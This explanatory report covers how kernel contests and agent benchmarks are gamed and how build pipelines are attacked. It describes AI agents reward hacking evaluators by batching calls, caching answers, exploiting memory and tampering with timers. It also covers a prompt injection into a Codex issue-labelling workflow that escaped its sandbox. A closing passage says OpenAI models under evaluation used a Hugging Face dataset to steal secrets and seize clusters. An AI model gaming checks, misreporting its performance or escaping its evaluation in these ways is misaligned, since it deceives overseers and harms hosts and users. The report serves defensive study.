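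The host can score a trained model in a separate program, but can't time a very short kernel that way. GPU MODE's *PyGPUBench* explains that the timing markers only work in the same process (running program) as the kernel. The contestant's Python code therefore runs inside the program that judges it, and can replace the functions that generate the inputs, compare the outputs or read the clock.

In *GPU MODE Home Challenge Evaluator Audit*, an outside developer, josusanmartin (2026), found that the evaluation program for 11 GPU MODE leaderboards accepted false results from submissions that tampered with it. On one leaderboard, the false time was 11.5 microseconds, while the best genuine entry took almost 40,000 microseconds. Other people seem to have found the flaw earlier, since some public scores were already at one nanosecond.

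GPU MODE's newer tool, PyGPUBench, makes such tampering harder. Its main loop is compiled C++ instead of Python, and it writes the results to a file that the submission can't reopen. It also hides the inputs until just before each call and checks the output in random order. The submission still shares memory with the tool, so a sophisticated attack could succeed. GPU MODE accepts this risk because it considers a reward-hacking language model unlikely to write such an attack. That may soon change, since AI models have already produced exploits for Lean's kernel. The host can at least compare the outputs in a separate process, even if the timing has to stay in the same process as the submission.

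Shared memory also contributes to a simpler cheat. If the evaluation program runs the reference first, keeps a copy of the answer and releases the memory that held the original, the GPU may give that same memory to the submission for its output. A kernel that does nothing will then appear to return the right answer, because the answer is still there. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a fix, which is to keep the reference's memory allocated until the comparison is over.

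The best-known early failure of a kernel verifier also involved memory. In February 2025, Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write and improve kernels, and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over the standard PyTorch versions. Outsiders could not confirm them, and Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels. Within days Sakana admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and used it to avoid the correctness check in some cases, according to a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company had not set out to cheat anyone and had trusted the manipulated score itself. It apologised, strengthened its evaluation and began revising its paper and results, according to the longer extract in *AI CUDA Engineer*.

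### One call that did the work of fifteen

A submission can exploit the way the evaluation program takes its measurements without changing the program's functions. This happened in an NVIDIA contest on GPU MODE, in a round that ran from 17 January to 13 February 2026 according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell NVFP4 Hackathon Terms and Conditions*. Each call to a submission had to perform a group of matrix multiplications. The evaluation program called the submission on 15 inputs in a row, measured the total time and divided it by 15.

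In a post of 9 March, GPU MODE (2026) analysed an AI agent's entry that exploited this. The entry gathered all 15 problems and solved them in a single kernel launch. The other 14 calls did no GPU work and only returned results.

The GPU still did all the arithmetic, so the gain came from somewhere else. Starting a kernel takes time even if it has almost nothing to do. In GPU MODE's profiling, a kernel with one unit of work took 19.6 microseconds, and one with 148 units took only 24.3. Let $s$ be the start-up time and $w$ the time for the work in one call. An honest entry takes $s+w$ per call. The cheating entry pays for start-up once and reports $(s+15w)/15$, so it appears faster by a factor of

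$$\frac{s+w}{w+s/15}.$$

If the start-up time dwarfs the work, this factor approaches 15. If the work dominates, it is close to 1. GPU MODE's measurements follow this pattern, with times in microseconds:

| Test case | One honest call | All 15 in one launch | Reported time per call | False speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.75 | 72.51 | 4.83 | 3.88 |
| 3 | 21.34 | 126.98 | 8.47 | 2.52 |
| 2 | 39.23 | 345.98 | 23.07 | 1.70 |
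| 1 (forced by GPU MODE) | 55.49 | 770.43 | 51.36 | 1.08 |

The agent's code turned the batching trick off for test case 1, where it would have gained only 8%, so the trick was almost certainly deliberate.

All the answers were right, but the speed-up would disappear in real use. A kernel inside an AI model usually has to finish one step before the input to the next step exists, so it can't collect 15 inputs in advance.

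The first proposed repair was to copy the inputs and shuffle their order in each round, so that a submission couldn't recognise them. In *Fix batch-and-skip benchmark exploit via per-call timing*, a pull request opened in February, nataliakokoromyti pointed out that a submission could still recognise inputs by their shape, wait until it had all 15, and then solve them together. The pull request proposed timing every call separately. After each call, the evaluation program would wait for the GPU to finish everything in its queue and, in ranked runs, then check the output. A submission that postponed its work would fail the check, and one that did the work immediately would incur the start-up overhead on every call, as an honest entry does. The pull request also fixed an indentation mistake that had caused the old code to check only the last of the 15 outputs.

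An honest entry does the same work in every call, so the average of 15 separate times should equal the old total divided by 15, and its score should not change. This assumes that the additional timing and waiting add no time. nataliakokoromyti estimated that they add about 5 microseconds per call, or 75 per round. A reviewer, G-structure, tried the repair on a known honest kernel, and its score rose from about 23 microseconds to 266, an increase of roughly 1,040%.

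If every entry has the same delay, the order on the leaderboard should not change, but the relative differences shrink. With 243 microseconds added to each, two kernels that take 20 and 23 microseconds score 263 and 266. The faster kernel's lead falls from 13% to about 1%, which random variation can easily reverse.

G-structure proposed a faster test. When a call returns, the evaluation program computes a fingerprint of the output, a weighted sum of a few hundred randomly chosen values. It recomputes the fingerprint after the last call. If the two differ, the submission changed the output after the call returned. This added only 13.9% to the measured time in G-structure's test. The program doesn't need to check every call. If a submission leaves all its work to the last of 15 calls, checking one call at random will catch it 14 times out of 15, and checking two different calls will always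 catch it, provided the sampled values changed. The test assumes the submission uses only the normal queue, so the host has to forbid others.

Another option is to run the heavy checks separately and rank entries by a lightly checked run. The submission must then be unable to detect which run it is in, or it will manipulate its score only when the heavy checks are absent. In April the pull request was still open.

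### Answers remembered from the warm-up

A later GPU MODE contest had a related flaw. Entries had to compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of batches of matrices, a common but slow calculation. In July 2026, an entry written by an AI agent, Twinkle, reached first place with a score of 1.2 milliseconds, when second place was at 7.1. *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* describes how the agent did this.

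The evaluation program called each submission once to check its answers, then timed it on matrices with the same contents. Twinkle's entry solved each matrix during the untimed call, stored the answer, and looked it up once the timer was running. The timed run took 1.2 milliseconds, most of it spent recognising the matrix. Twinkle's best legitimate version took 29.9 milliseconds, about 25 times as long, and wouldn't have made the top twenty.

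Every answer was correct, so no correctness test could have caught this. The evaluation program cleared the GPU's cache before each timed call, but that removes only recently used data from the chip, not results the submission has stored elsewhere. The defences in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) include copying the inputs and clearing the cache, but these two steps would not be enough if the inputs' contents stay the same.

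Twinkle's remedy is to give the submission an input it hasn't seen before on every timed call, so stored answers are useless wherever the submission hides them. Keeping an input secret isn't enough if the host uses it twice, because the submission can store its answer from the first timed call and return it on the second. The host can prepare all the inputs before the timer starts, so generating them doesn't distort the score.

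The entry was no longer on GPU MODE's leaderboard by the time Twinkle published the account. Twinkle noted that remembering answers is a good optimisation for a service that often receives the same matrix. In this contest it was a false claim, because the task was to solve new matrices.

### Fast on the test inputs, wrong on others

A submission can also do less work than the task requires, without tampering with the timer. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) audited the top five entries in each of four GPU MODE contests from summer 2026. All 20 had passed the contests' scored tests, but 18 failed at least once on further inputs.

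One contest asked for QR factorisations, which write a matrix $A$ as the product of a matrix $Q$ with perpendicular columns of length 1 and a matrix $R$ with only zeros below its diagonal. The winning entry took 1.22 milliseconds, while NVIDIA's standard routine took 131, or 107 times as long. Fountoulakis and colleagues tested the winning entry on 1,050 cases, using the contest's own generator and checker. The entry failed 155 of them, sometimes returning values that were not finite numbers. The other four entries failed 46, 327, 3 and 357 cases. NVIDIA's routine passed them all.

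Four of the five entries contained special code for the kinds of matrix that the generator produces. One checked four matrices in a batch and, if they seemed to match a particular construction, processed only 768 of each matrix's 1,024 columns. The line between optimisation and cheating is hard to draw exactly. Twinkle's honest solver also used faster methods for matrices with a special structure. That is sound if the program confirms the structure of every matrix before relying on it and otherwise uses a general method. Checking only a few matrices in a batch works on the contest's tests but could give wrong results on other batches.

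New inputs for the final ranking would have quickly exposed most of these entries. However, the entry with three failures was wrong on only about 0.3% of cases, so a host would need roughly 1,050 random inputs for a 95% chance of catching it. An expert could find such a fault with fewer inputs by choosing numerically difficult ones.

The tolerance matters too. The checker accepted a factorisation if, among other conditions,

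$$\lVert R-Q^{T}A\rVert_1 \le 20\,n\,\varepsilon\,\lVert A\rVert_1,$$

where $n$ is the number of rows and $\varepsilon = 2^{-23}$ is the precision of the number format. The permitted error grows with $n$, as is usual, because rounding errors accumulate in larger calculations. Fountoulakis and colleagues tested what this allows by rounding the inputs from 24 significant bits to 8 before calling NVIDIA's routine. For matrices with at least 1,024 rows, the checker rejected only 49 of 450 results. A contestant could therefore throw away much of the precision on large matrices, gain speed and usually pass. Like the formal statement of a conjecture, the tolerance defines what the host is actually asking for.

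### KernelGuard: looking for cheats in the code

GPU MODE added a detector to KernelBot in 2026. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues) describes how the detector combines rules, physical limits and a language model.

The rules search the submitted code for known tricks without running it. Experts wrote the first rules. Like AutoResearchClaw's list of forbidden functions, they can't cover every way of writing a trick, but they take almost no time to apply.

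The physical limits catch times that no hardware could achieve. If a calculation needs $F$ arithmetic operations and has to move $M$ bytes of data, a GPU that performs at most $P$ operations and moves at most $B$ bytes per second needs a time of at least

$$t_{\min}=\max\left(\frac{F}{P},\;\frac{M}{B}\right).$$

Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates the minimum time needed to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an H100 GPU. The arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds and moving the data at least 0.029, so any reported time below 0.138 milliseconds is false. The one-nanosecond scores that josusanmartin noticed are an extreme case. One was for a task whose largest multiplication needs 172 billion operations, and finishing those in a nanosecond would require about 170,000 times the H100's peak speed.

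This test has no false positives if the host has the right values for the hardware and has counted only unavoidable work, but it misses cheating that doesn't push the reported time below $t_{\min}$. It cannot catch the entry that batched 15 calls, because that entry did the work of all 15, so its total time was at least $15\,t_{\min}$ and its average at least $t_{\min}$.

The language model uses tools to check submissions for cheating. When it is highly confident, its finding becomes a new rule, which can catch the same trick with little computation. KernelBot received 182,798 submissions in the 32 days that Baslak and colleagues studied, or about one every 15 seconds, so examining each one slowly would have taken a lot of computation. A written rule also gives the same result every time, and a person can read it.

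In three contests for AMD's GPUs, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were identified as hacks before GPU MODE switched KernelGuard on, compared with 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) afterwards. Some of the drop may have other causes, since contestants behave differently early and late in a contest, and some may have stopped cheating because of the publicity. Both counts also omit cheats that nobody recognised.

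### Honest kernels that a detector rejects

These percentages leave out the honest submissions that a detector rejects by mistake. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest submissions would reject about 408 of them among the later 40,998 entries, more than twice the number of hacked submissions (152). Before KernelGuard, the same error rate would have rejected about 1,370 honest submissions, when there were 4,889 hacked ones. As a detector deters more cheating, a larger share of its rejections will be wrong unless the host also reduces its error rate.

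The host has to choose how strictly to check submissions. The public software package *KernelGuard* has a default setting and a stricter one for "higher-recall" review, which aims to miss fewer cheats. Stricter settings usually flag more honest code too.

aaronjohnson, in *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, describes being on the wrong side of such a decision. The contestant had written a kernel for a prefix sum, a kind of running total, with help from Claude, and then changed one standard setting that affects how the GPU overlaps loading data with computing. The kernel passed every correctness test. An AI reviewer called it legitimate and found no evidence of reward hacking. The platform nevertheless announced that it had detected reward hacking and kept the kernel off the leaderboard.

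This case happened on METR's Kernel Reward Hacking Challenge, not KernelBot, so it isn't evidence about KernelGuard's error rate. The kernel's speed wasn't suspicious either, since it processed about 423,000 elements per second, slightly fewer than the contestant's own baseline of 430,000. The reviewer had cleared the kernel, so the mistake presumably happened when the platform turned the review into a verdict. Such a fault is easy to fix once someone reports it, as aaronjohnson did.

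A wrongly rejected contestant loses a place or a prize, and others may start avoiding legitimate techniques that look risky. A host can limit the harm by investigating a submission that a rule flags before rejecting it, unless the reported time is physically impossible. The host can also rerun the code with new inputs, which produces evidence that both sides can examine. With hundreds of thousands of submissions, people can't review every flag, but they can review those that affect the top of the leaderboard and those that a contestant disputes.

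### How many agent benchmarks a model can cheat

Score manipulation affects agent benchmarks as well as kernel contests. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for AI agents, such as repairing a program or configuring a server, each with a verifier that tests the outcome. Developers report the scores as evidence of what their models can do and also train models on similar tasks.

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. They told three leading models to pass each task's verifier without solving the task, and did not show them the verifier's code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they succeeded on 13 of 89 tasks. One task required the agent to set up a virtual screen with three resolutions. Some agents instead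 replaced the program that reports the resolutions with one that printed the expected answer.

An AI judge separated the cheats from genuine solutions. The researchers checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand and found no false alarms. The 16% is the share of tasks a model can cheat on when told to, so it doesn't show how often models cheat unprompted.

Zhong and colleagues then built a system that improves a verifier over repeated rounds. One agent, the hacker, has up to three attempts to pass the verifier without doing the task. If it succeeds, a second agent, the fixer, changes a copy of the verifier to reject that cheat. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the change only if the solver still passes. The hacker then tries to cheat the improved verifier, and the process repeats until the hacker finds no more cheats or ten rounds have passed.

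The researchers added two things to this. The hacker may read the verifier's code, which gives it an advantage over the agents that the verifier will face later. Tasks that share evaluation code also share their repairs, so a fix for a manipulated timer, for instance, has to be found only once. They ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the result against a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Share of attempts that passed the verifier | KernelBench, before and after | Terminal-Bench, before and after |
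|---|---|---|
| Cheats based on a description of a known trick | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
| Cheats the model devised itself | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |
| Honest solutions | 98% → 98% | 76% → 65% |

The zeros for KernelBench are impressive, but Zhong and colleagues collected the cheating kernels once and scored the same ones against each version of the verifier. The attackers therefore could not adapt to the new defences, whereas a contestant with many submissions could. The loop's own hacker, which did adapt, was still finding new cheats when the researchers stopped the run after about 24 hours.

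The 98% for honest solutions on KernelBench also required a repair. To save time, the researchers had used a fixed reference solution there instead of a solver agent. The fixer blocked a standard PyTorch function for loading custom kernels. The reference solution never called this function, but nearly every honest contestant would. The final verifier rejected every honest solution in the test until the researchers had the fixer relax two of its defences. A verifier that rejects everything also blocks every cheat, so a host has to test with varied honest solutions as well as attacks.

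Terminal-Bench was harder because its tasks have less in common. Some tasks can't be fixed by changing the verifier. In one task, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion. To check the task, the host would have to observe the disk from outside.

Tests miss some cheats, so another approach is to have a model read each solution afterwards. Shetty and Jain (2025) did this for GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real software. Their HackDetector gives GPT-5 the tests, an expert's solution, the model's solution and a written description of what counts as cheating. GPT-5 judges each case several times independently, and HackDetector takes the majority verdict. On average, it classed 30% of the models' attempts as hacks, and 18% of all attempts were hacks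 that passed the correctness tests. Some hacks stored the results of earlier calls or removed features from the software to make it faster.

Voting reduces random mistakes. If each of five independent judgements were wrong 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But the judgements come from one model with one set of instructions, so it may make the same mistake five times. Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of detected hacks by hand to improve the system, which reduces false accusations but doesn't reveal the hacks it missed. GSO's demanding target also helps, because a solution must reach 95% of the expert's speed-up to count, and many crude tricks don't reach that.

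### Whether the model or the submitter cheated

In many benchmarks, developers run their own agents and send in the results, so a false score can come from either the model or the submitter. Terminal-Bench introduced separate penalties for the two cases in April 2026. If a model exploits a loophole, such as finding the solution on the internet, that attempt scores zero and the rest of the submission stands. If the submitter alters the benchmark to the agent's advantage or gives the agent information about specific tasks, the organisers remove the whole submission and decide case by case whether the submitter's organisation may try again.

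The organisers had examples of each. The developers of one agent, OB-1, had stored encrypted solutions inside its program. They lost their place on the leaderboard and apologised publicly. Another agent, Pilot, came with the tests for every task. Its developers called this an accident, and the organisers invited them to resubmit. A third, ForgeCode, had downloaded solutions during its runs and copied them into its own instructions. The organisers set the scores for those attempts to zero.

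To make this distinction, the organisers need to know how the agent got its advantage, but not anyone's motive. So Terminal-Bench requires a full record of the agent's actions for every successful attempt. An AI judge reads these records, and submitters can challenge its findings. The organisers planned to publish the judge so that submitters could check their own work before submitting it.

A record from the submitter's machine is weaker evidence than a run on the host's machine, because a dishonest submitter could edit the record. Zhong and colleagues apply their method only to cheating by models for a similar reason. A developer who controls the program around the agent can give the agent the answers, and no improvement to the verifier will prevent that.

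### Should the verifier be public?

GPU MODE and EinsteinArena both publish their evaluation code, and both have had to repair it after contestants exploited it. Twinkle spent days on better mathematics before reading the evaluation code closely and finding that "the shortest path ran through its timer boundary". Zhong and colleagues also saw that reading the evaluation code helped hackers find exploits. KernelBench calculates a speed-up by dividing the reference's time by the submission's time, so a submission can also raise its score by slowing down the reference. Hackers who could read the verifier did this twice on one task, and one of them achieved a "speed-up" of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts without access to the verifier did this.

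Some hosts therefore keep part of the verifier secret. *CANN Bench* (2026), a kernel benchmark for Huawei's Ascend processors, publishes the principles of its defences but not the details of what triggers them.

Secrecy alone gives little protection, however. Models that had never seen the verifiers exploited the 323 vulnerable tasks, and models without access to the original KernelBench verifier beat it in 76% of attempts. A contestant who can submit hundreds of times learns something from each score. Publishing the code lets outsiders find and repair flaws. josusanmartin and nataliakokoromyti worked from GPU MODE's public code, and Fountoulakis and colleagues could audit the winners because GPU MODE had published its generator and checker.

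A contest host can publish the verifier code that generates inputs, times calls and compares outputs, while keeping the random seeds secret. The host can quickly replace a leaked seed, but would have to repair a leaked design flaw. Before the contest opens, the host should also let its own red team read everything, as Zhong and colleagues did, because some contestants will work out the parts they can't read.

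The case for secrecy is stronger for rules that detect known tricks, because a contestant with a copy can keep rewriting a cheat until the rules no longer match it. KernelGuard's public package allows this, so KernelBot has to rely on its language model to detect the rewritten versions. But an honest contestant can't show that a hidden rule is mistaken, so a host with secret rules needs someone who can read them and hear appeals.

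## Pull requests that run on a project's build servers

Like contest organisers, ordinary software projects run strangers' code, but often without anyone deciding to, because their servers automatically test each proposed change. These contributors have no score to manipulate, but the same servers often help to publish the software, so a contributor who takes control of a test may be able to put malicious code into the next release and infect everyone who installs it.

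### What a build server does

On GitHub, a project describes its automatic jobs in files called workflows. Each workflow lists the events that start it, such as a new pull request, and the commands to run. When a contributor opens a pull request, GitHub assigns a build machine, which downloads the project with the contributor's change, compiles it, runs the tests and reports whether they passed. The tests and compilation scripts are part of the project, so the contributor can change them too. A job meant to test a corrected formula would also run a test file the contributor added to search the machine for passwords.

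GitHub gives every job a temporary token, which may be read-only or may also let the job change the project's code and releases. For a pull request from an outsider, the token is normally read-only, and GitHub withholds the project's other secrets. A project can override this by using the `pull_request_target` event to start the workflow. The job then runs with the project's own privileges and can access its secrets, as GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) explains. This allows tasks such as labelling a pull request, which a read-only token does not. But if the workflow also runs the contributor's code, that code has the same access.

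The project can require a maintainer's approval before an outsider's job starts, and it can choose which machine runs the job. GitHub's own build machines each last for only one job. Projects that need unusual hardware can connect their own machines, which by default keep running from one job to the next.

### PyTorch's persistent machines

PyTorch, the machine-learning library, needs GPUs and other special hardware to test its code, and in 2023 it ran some of its tests on persistent machines. It used GitHub's default rule, which required approval only for first-time contributors. In August 2023, two security researchers reported to Meta, which handled PyTorch's bug bounties, that an outsider could use this setup to gain access to PyTorch's releases. They published their account in January 2024.

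Some contributors to PyTorch began by correcting a typo. Once the project had accepted that correction, their later pull requests ran without approval, as Simon Willison noted in a link-blog entry, *14th January 2024* (2024). The project's setting required approval only until a contributor's first change was accepted, so accepting a spelling correction allowed the same people to run whatever code they sent next.

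The researchers' own test job had few privileges. But because the machine was persistent, they could leave a program on it that kept running after the job ended. Later jobs on that machine came from other people, and some brought tokens that could change the project. Suppose that only one job in 20 brings such a token. The chance that at least one of the next $k$ jobs does is

$$1-0.95^k,$$

which passes 95% at 59 jobs. PyTorch typically ran more than ten workflows an hour, so an intruder would not have had to wait long.

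The researchers used a token captured this way to obtain the credentials of PyTorch's bots (accounts that programs use), which gave access to more than 93 of the organisation's repositories (project folders on GitHub). They also obtained cloud keys that could upload PyTorch releases. To demonstrate their access, they changed the title of a release but not the software. They also noticed that they could have used one bot to propose a change to the protected main code, another to approve it and a third to merge it. Requiring a second account's approval gives little protection if an attacker can steal both accounts' credentials from the same place.

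GPUs are expensive, and resetting a machine after every job leaves it idle for a while, so a host that reruns training scripts on its own GPUs faces much the same problem as PyTorch. PyTorch accepts persistent machines, which are not reset between jobs, for testing but not for anything it publishes. Its *Security Policy*, in the copy supplied with version 2.6.0, requires approval for test runs from all non-members. Because some test machines are persistent, PyTorch assumes that an intruder could already be on them and does not rely on GitHub's store of secrets, which passes secrets to jobs. Release builds run on cloud machines that PyTorch rents for a single build, and they reuse nothing from earlier builds. The credentials for publishing never go into GitHub's store, so a person has to carry out the last step by hand.

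### Ultralytics: from a build job to a malicious release

The researchers reached PyTorch's releases before any known attacker did, but an attacker did reach those of Ultralytics, an AI library for recognising objects in images. The library had almost 60 million downloads when the attacker published a malicious version on 4 December 2024, according to *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* on Bruce Schneier's blog. That version downloaded a program that mines cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. The attacker got in through script injection, a known type of flaw that someone had already reported.

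Script injection can happen when a workflow inserts details of a pull request, such as its title or branch name, into a command. GitHub inserts the text before the shell, the program that carries out commands, reads the line. If the text contains symbols with a special meaning, the shell may execute part of it, even if the workflow never runs the contributor's code. InfoQ (2026) recommends putting the text in a variable. The shell then looks up the text when it runs the command and can treat it as data.

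The attacker reached the release through the project's cache. Build jobs save downloaded packages and compiled parts in a cache so that later jobs can start faster. If a job that an outsider controls can write to the cache and the release job reads from it, the outsider can choose part of what goes into the release. According to the security company Socket, the attacker created the first two malicious versions this way.

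Both versions carried a valid signed statement of which project and workflow had produced them. The statement was true, because the project's genuine workflow had built them, but from poisoned inputs. *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, credits these statements with making the attack easier to audit. They help investigators trace where a package came from, but they don't show that it is harmless to install.

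A shared cache can also undo two other good precautions: giving a job a read-only token and keeping secrets out of it. *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* describes a workflow in Angular, a framework for building websites, that had both precautions but also a script-injection flaw. The flaw seemed useless to an attacker by itself, but the cache connected the job to others with more privileges.

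According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the first malicious version was available for about 12 hours. The second appeared three and a half hours after the first was removed from PyPI, because the build process was still compromised. On 7 December the attacker used a stolen token to publish two more versions to PyPI without using the build server.

PyPI (2025) advises projects to replace permanent tokens with "trusted publishing", in which each build gets a token that works for a limited purpose and soon expires. If Ultralytics had not had a permanent token to steal, the last two releases would have failed. The first two would still have been published, because the real release job would have received its temporary token as usual. PyPI therefore also suggests that a person approve each publication. This can stop an unplanned release, but it may not stop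 a planned one that contains a poisoned file.

### What GitHub has changed

Projects kept making the mistake that `pull_request_target` makes easy. The worst example in *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks* (Trent, 2026) is Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. In February 2026 a group called TeamPCP found a Trivy workflow that ran contributors' code with the project's secrets, and stole a powerful token. The project replaced its credentials, but not completely. On 19 March the group used its remaining access to redirect most version tags of two Trivy add-ons to malicious code. A tag is a version name that its owner can point to different code. Many other projects' workflows referred to the add-ons by tag, so their next runs executed the malicious code.

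The attack spread to LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models, which had two malicious releases on PyPI, according to the monitoring company Datadog. A project can protect itself against moved tags by requesting an exact commit, identified by a fingerprint of its contents, but it must then update the fingerprint to get a newer version. Datadog also found that 38% of organisations had at least one workflow that was open to script injection or had a dangerous trigger.

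For years, GitHub relied on teaching developers to use the `pull_request_target` trigger safely. Le Monde Informatique's *GitHub Actions bloque enfin les attaques ciblant les pull request* reported in June 2026 that the company had begun to block attacks that use it. In September, GitHub added a setting that limits what a job may do with the cache. Gooding (2026), in *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk*, connects this change to recent compromises. GitHub then announced that it would block `pull_request_target` by default in all public repositories from 2 December, a month later than first planned. Before the block, maintainers could see which of their workflows it would stop.

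A block that applies by default matters more than a setting that maintainers have to find. LeMagIT's *CI/CD : GitHub décline son arsenal pour limiter les attaques* (2026) points out that GitHub's tools will work only if projects use them. A maintainer who has never heard of cache poisoning won't look for a cache setting, but a default block protects that maintainer too. Projects that need the blocked trigger can allow it again, but they must then make sure the workflow never runs the contributor's code.

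### Attacks that consist only of text

The new block covers one trigger, but workflows can also start when someone posts an issue (a bug report or request) or a comment, which almost anyone can do on a public project.

On 1 September 2026 an attacker tried this on a large scale. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarises findings by the security company Radware, as reported by The Register. Radware found that, within about 45 minutes, the attacker posted at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments on 61 repositories, including those of Trivy and the machine-learning tool MLflow. Each contained a shell command inside a type of comment that GitHub doesn't display, so a maintainer reading the page wouldn't see it. If a workflow inserted the raw text into a command, the hidden command could run and try to send the job's secrets to the attacker.

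In the logs it examined, Radware found evidence that the command ran in at least two cases, but it could not tell whether the attacker had changed any code. Even a success rate of a few per cent makes an attack worthwhile when each attempt takes seconds. The posts came from 74 accounts, many with a real history of development work, so a rule against new accounts would have missed them. An earlier campaign, hackerbot-claw, used AI and ran code in more than half of the repositories it targeted, according to Datadog.

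The September commands were meant for the shell, which a careful maintainer can make treat text as data. This is much harder when a workflow gives the text to an AI agent. OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent with a public repository, had a workflow in which Codex read new issues and suggested labels. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) report that they wrote an issue whose text made the agent run code of their choice, an attack called prompt injection. The code escaped from the agent's sandbox and found secrets in the machine's memory. The researchers then used cache poisoning to get from the labelling job to the process that publishes Codex on npm, the public index of JavaScript packages, from which developers download it millions of times a month.

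A real attacker could have used this access to put malicious code into a later release. Every step after the first was a familiar type of failure, so separate caches or a job without valuable secrets could have prevented this access even though the agent followed the wrong instructions.

A language model receives its instructions and the submitted text as one sequence of tokens. A developer can tell it to ignore commands in the text, but can't guarantee that it will. GitHub therefore designs its own agent workflows as if the model will obey them. *Under the hood* (2026) sets out the design principles, which include giving agents no secrets and checking everything they write before it takes effect.

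To label issues, a host could run the agent in a job that has no secrets, can't write to the cache and can output only one word. A second job, without AI, would apply that word as a label if it is on the list of labels. A hostile issue could still get the wrong label, but it could not affect a release. InfoQ also recommends checking who wrote a comment before a workflow acts on it. Restricting the labelling workflow to project members would have kept Worty and Madder out, but it would have left strangers' issues unlabelled, and those probably need sorting most.

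### Stolen accounts are a different problem

StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* describes another campaign, in November 2026, in which the attacker used valid tokens belonging to real developers and bots rather than relying on a badly written workflow. The attacker opened a harmless-looking pull request to test what each token could do. If a token had enough access, the attacker added a program that steals secrets, let the build server run it, and then reversed the change and deleted the record of the run, usually within a minute.

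The security company Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts and 61,764 targeted repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. At least 1,835 repositories ran the program and lost credentials. The Hacker News' *Gheist Uses Stolen GitHub Tokens to Steal Private Repository Secrets* (2026) reported an earlier campaign in October that used 850 accounts.

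Most defences against strangers don't work when an attacker has stolen an account that is allowed to change the project. GitHub runs the job without requiring approval and gives it the project's secrets, because the account has permission. A disposable machine doesn't help either when the attacker can start a job that receives the secrets directly.

A project can require a second person to review changes to its main code, but this is not enough by itself. In some repositories the attacker put a new workflow on a temporary branch, a side copy of the code that such rules often don't cover. PyTorch prevents this for releases by running upload jobs only from protected branches. A host can also limit what a thief can do with a token by giving each one a short lifetime and access to a single repository. After a theft, the host has to replace every secret the job could reach. Trivy's experience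 suggests replacing them all at once, because a single forgotten credential can let the attacker back in.

### What the defences cost

Few projects can afford every defence for every job, and some defences make work for people who have done nothing wrong.

| Defence | What can happen without it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disposable machines | A program left by one job captures the secrets of later jobs | Set-up time for every job, and idle hardware |
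| No secrets in jobs that run outside code | The code copies the secrets | Tests that need a private service have to wait until after review |
| Read-only tokens | An outsider's job changes the code or a release | A separate job for labels and comments |
| Treating submitted text as data | A title or comment runs as a command | Someone has to check every workflow |
| Separate caches | A test job plants files in a release | Slower builds |
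| Separate release jobs | Whoever controls a test machine controls the release | A second set of machines and workflows to maintain |
| Human approval | Any stranger can start a job, or a release goes out that nobody planned | Maintainers' time and delays for newcomers |

Once a small project has set up read-only tokens and safe handling of text, it can have most of this protection with little continuing work, because GitHub's own machines are already disposable. Protection is more of a burden for projects that need special hardware or build large programs. PyTorch acknowledges that building without a cache is much slower, and it does so only for releases. Its tests still share a cache, so it forbids anyone to publish the files that test jobs produce or to run them on a machine with access to sensitive information. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes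 software-security guidance, similarly advises turning off all caching in release workflows.

Approval takes the most human time. If a project receives 40 outside pull requests a day, each needing three test runs, and a maintainer spends two minutes checking each run, approvals take four hours a day. Reading carefully is hard to keep up when nearly all the code is harmless. Regular contributors get their results within minutes, but newcomers wait for someone in another time zone to start their tests, and may have to wait again after fixing a mistake as small as a missing comma.

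PyTorch readily gives regular contributors write access to the repository, which reduces the number of approvals needed. This is kinder to contributors and saves maintainers work, but it makes each contributor's account worth stealing. To limit the damage a stolen account could do, PyTorch allows only administrators and a merge bot to change the main code, and the bot checks that the right people have reviewed each change. The bot's credentials are therefore among the project's most valuable, and PyTorch uses them only on disposable machines.

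## A dataset that ran code at Hugging Face

Hosts often open uploaded datasets automatically, sometimes on machines that also hold secrets, because a dataset seems safer than a pull request and people don't expect a table of measurements to run code. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI models that were under evaluation and looking for the solutions to their test used a dataset uploaded to Hugging Face to extract secrets from one of these machines. The models then took control of the machine and, within a day, reached several of Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of servers that software manages as one.

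### Why a hub opens the files people upload

Some datasets run to hundreds of gigabytes, so people want to look at one before downloading it. A hub such as Hugging Face therefore shows the first rows of a dataset, lets visitors search it and converts it to a common format that other programs can read. A program on the hub's servers, called a worker, has to open the files to do this. Nobody checks the files first, because a preview that took a day would be of little use.

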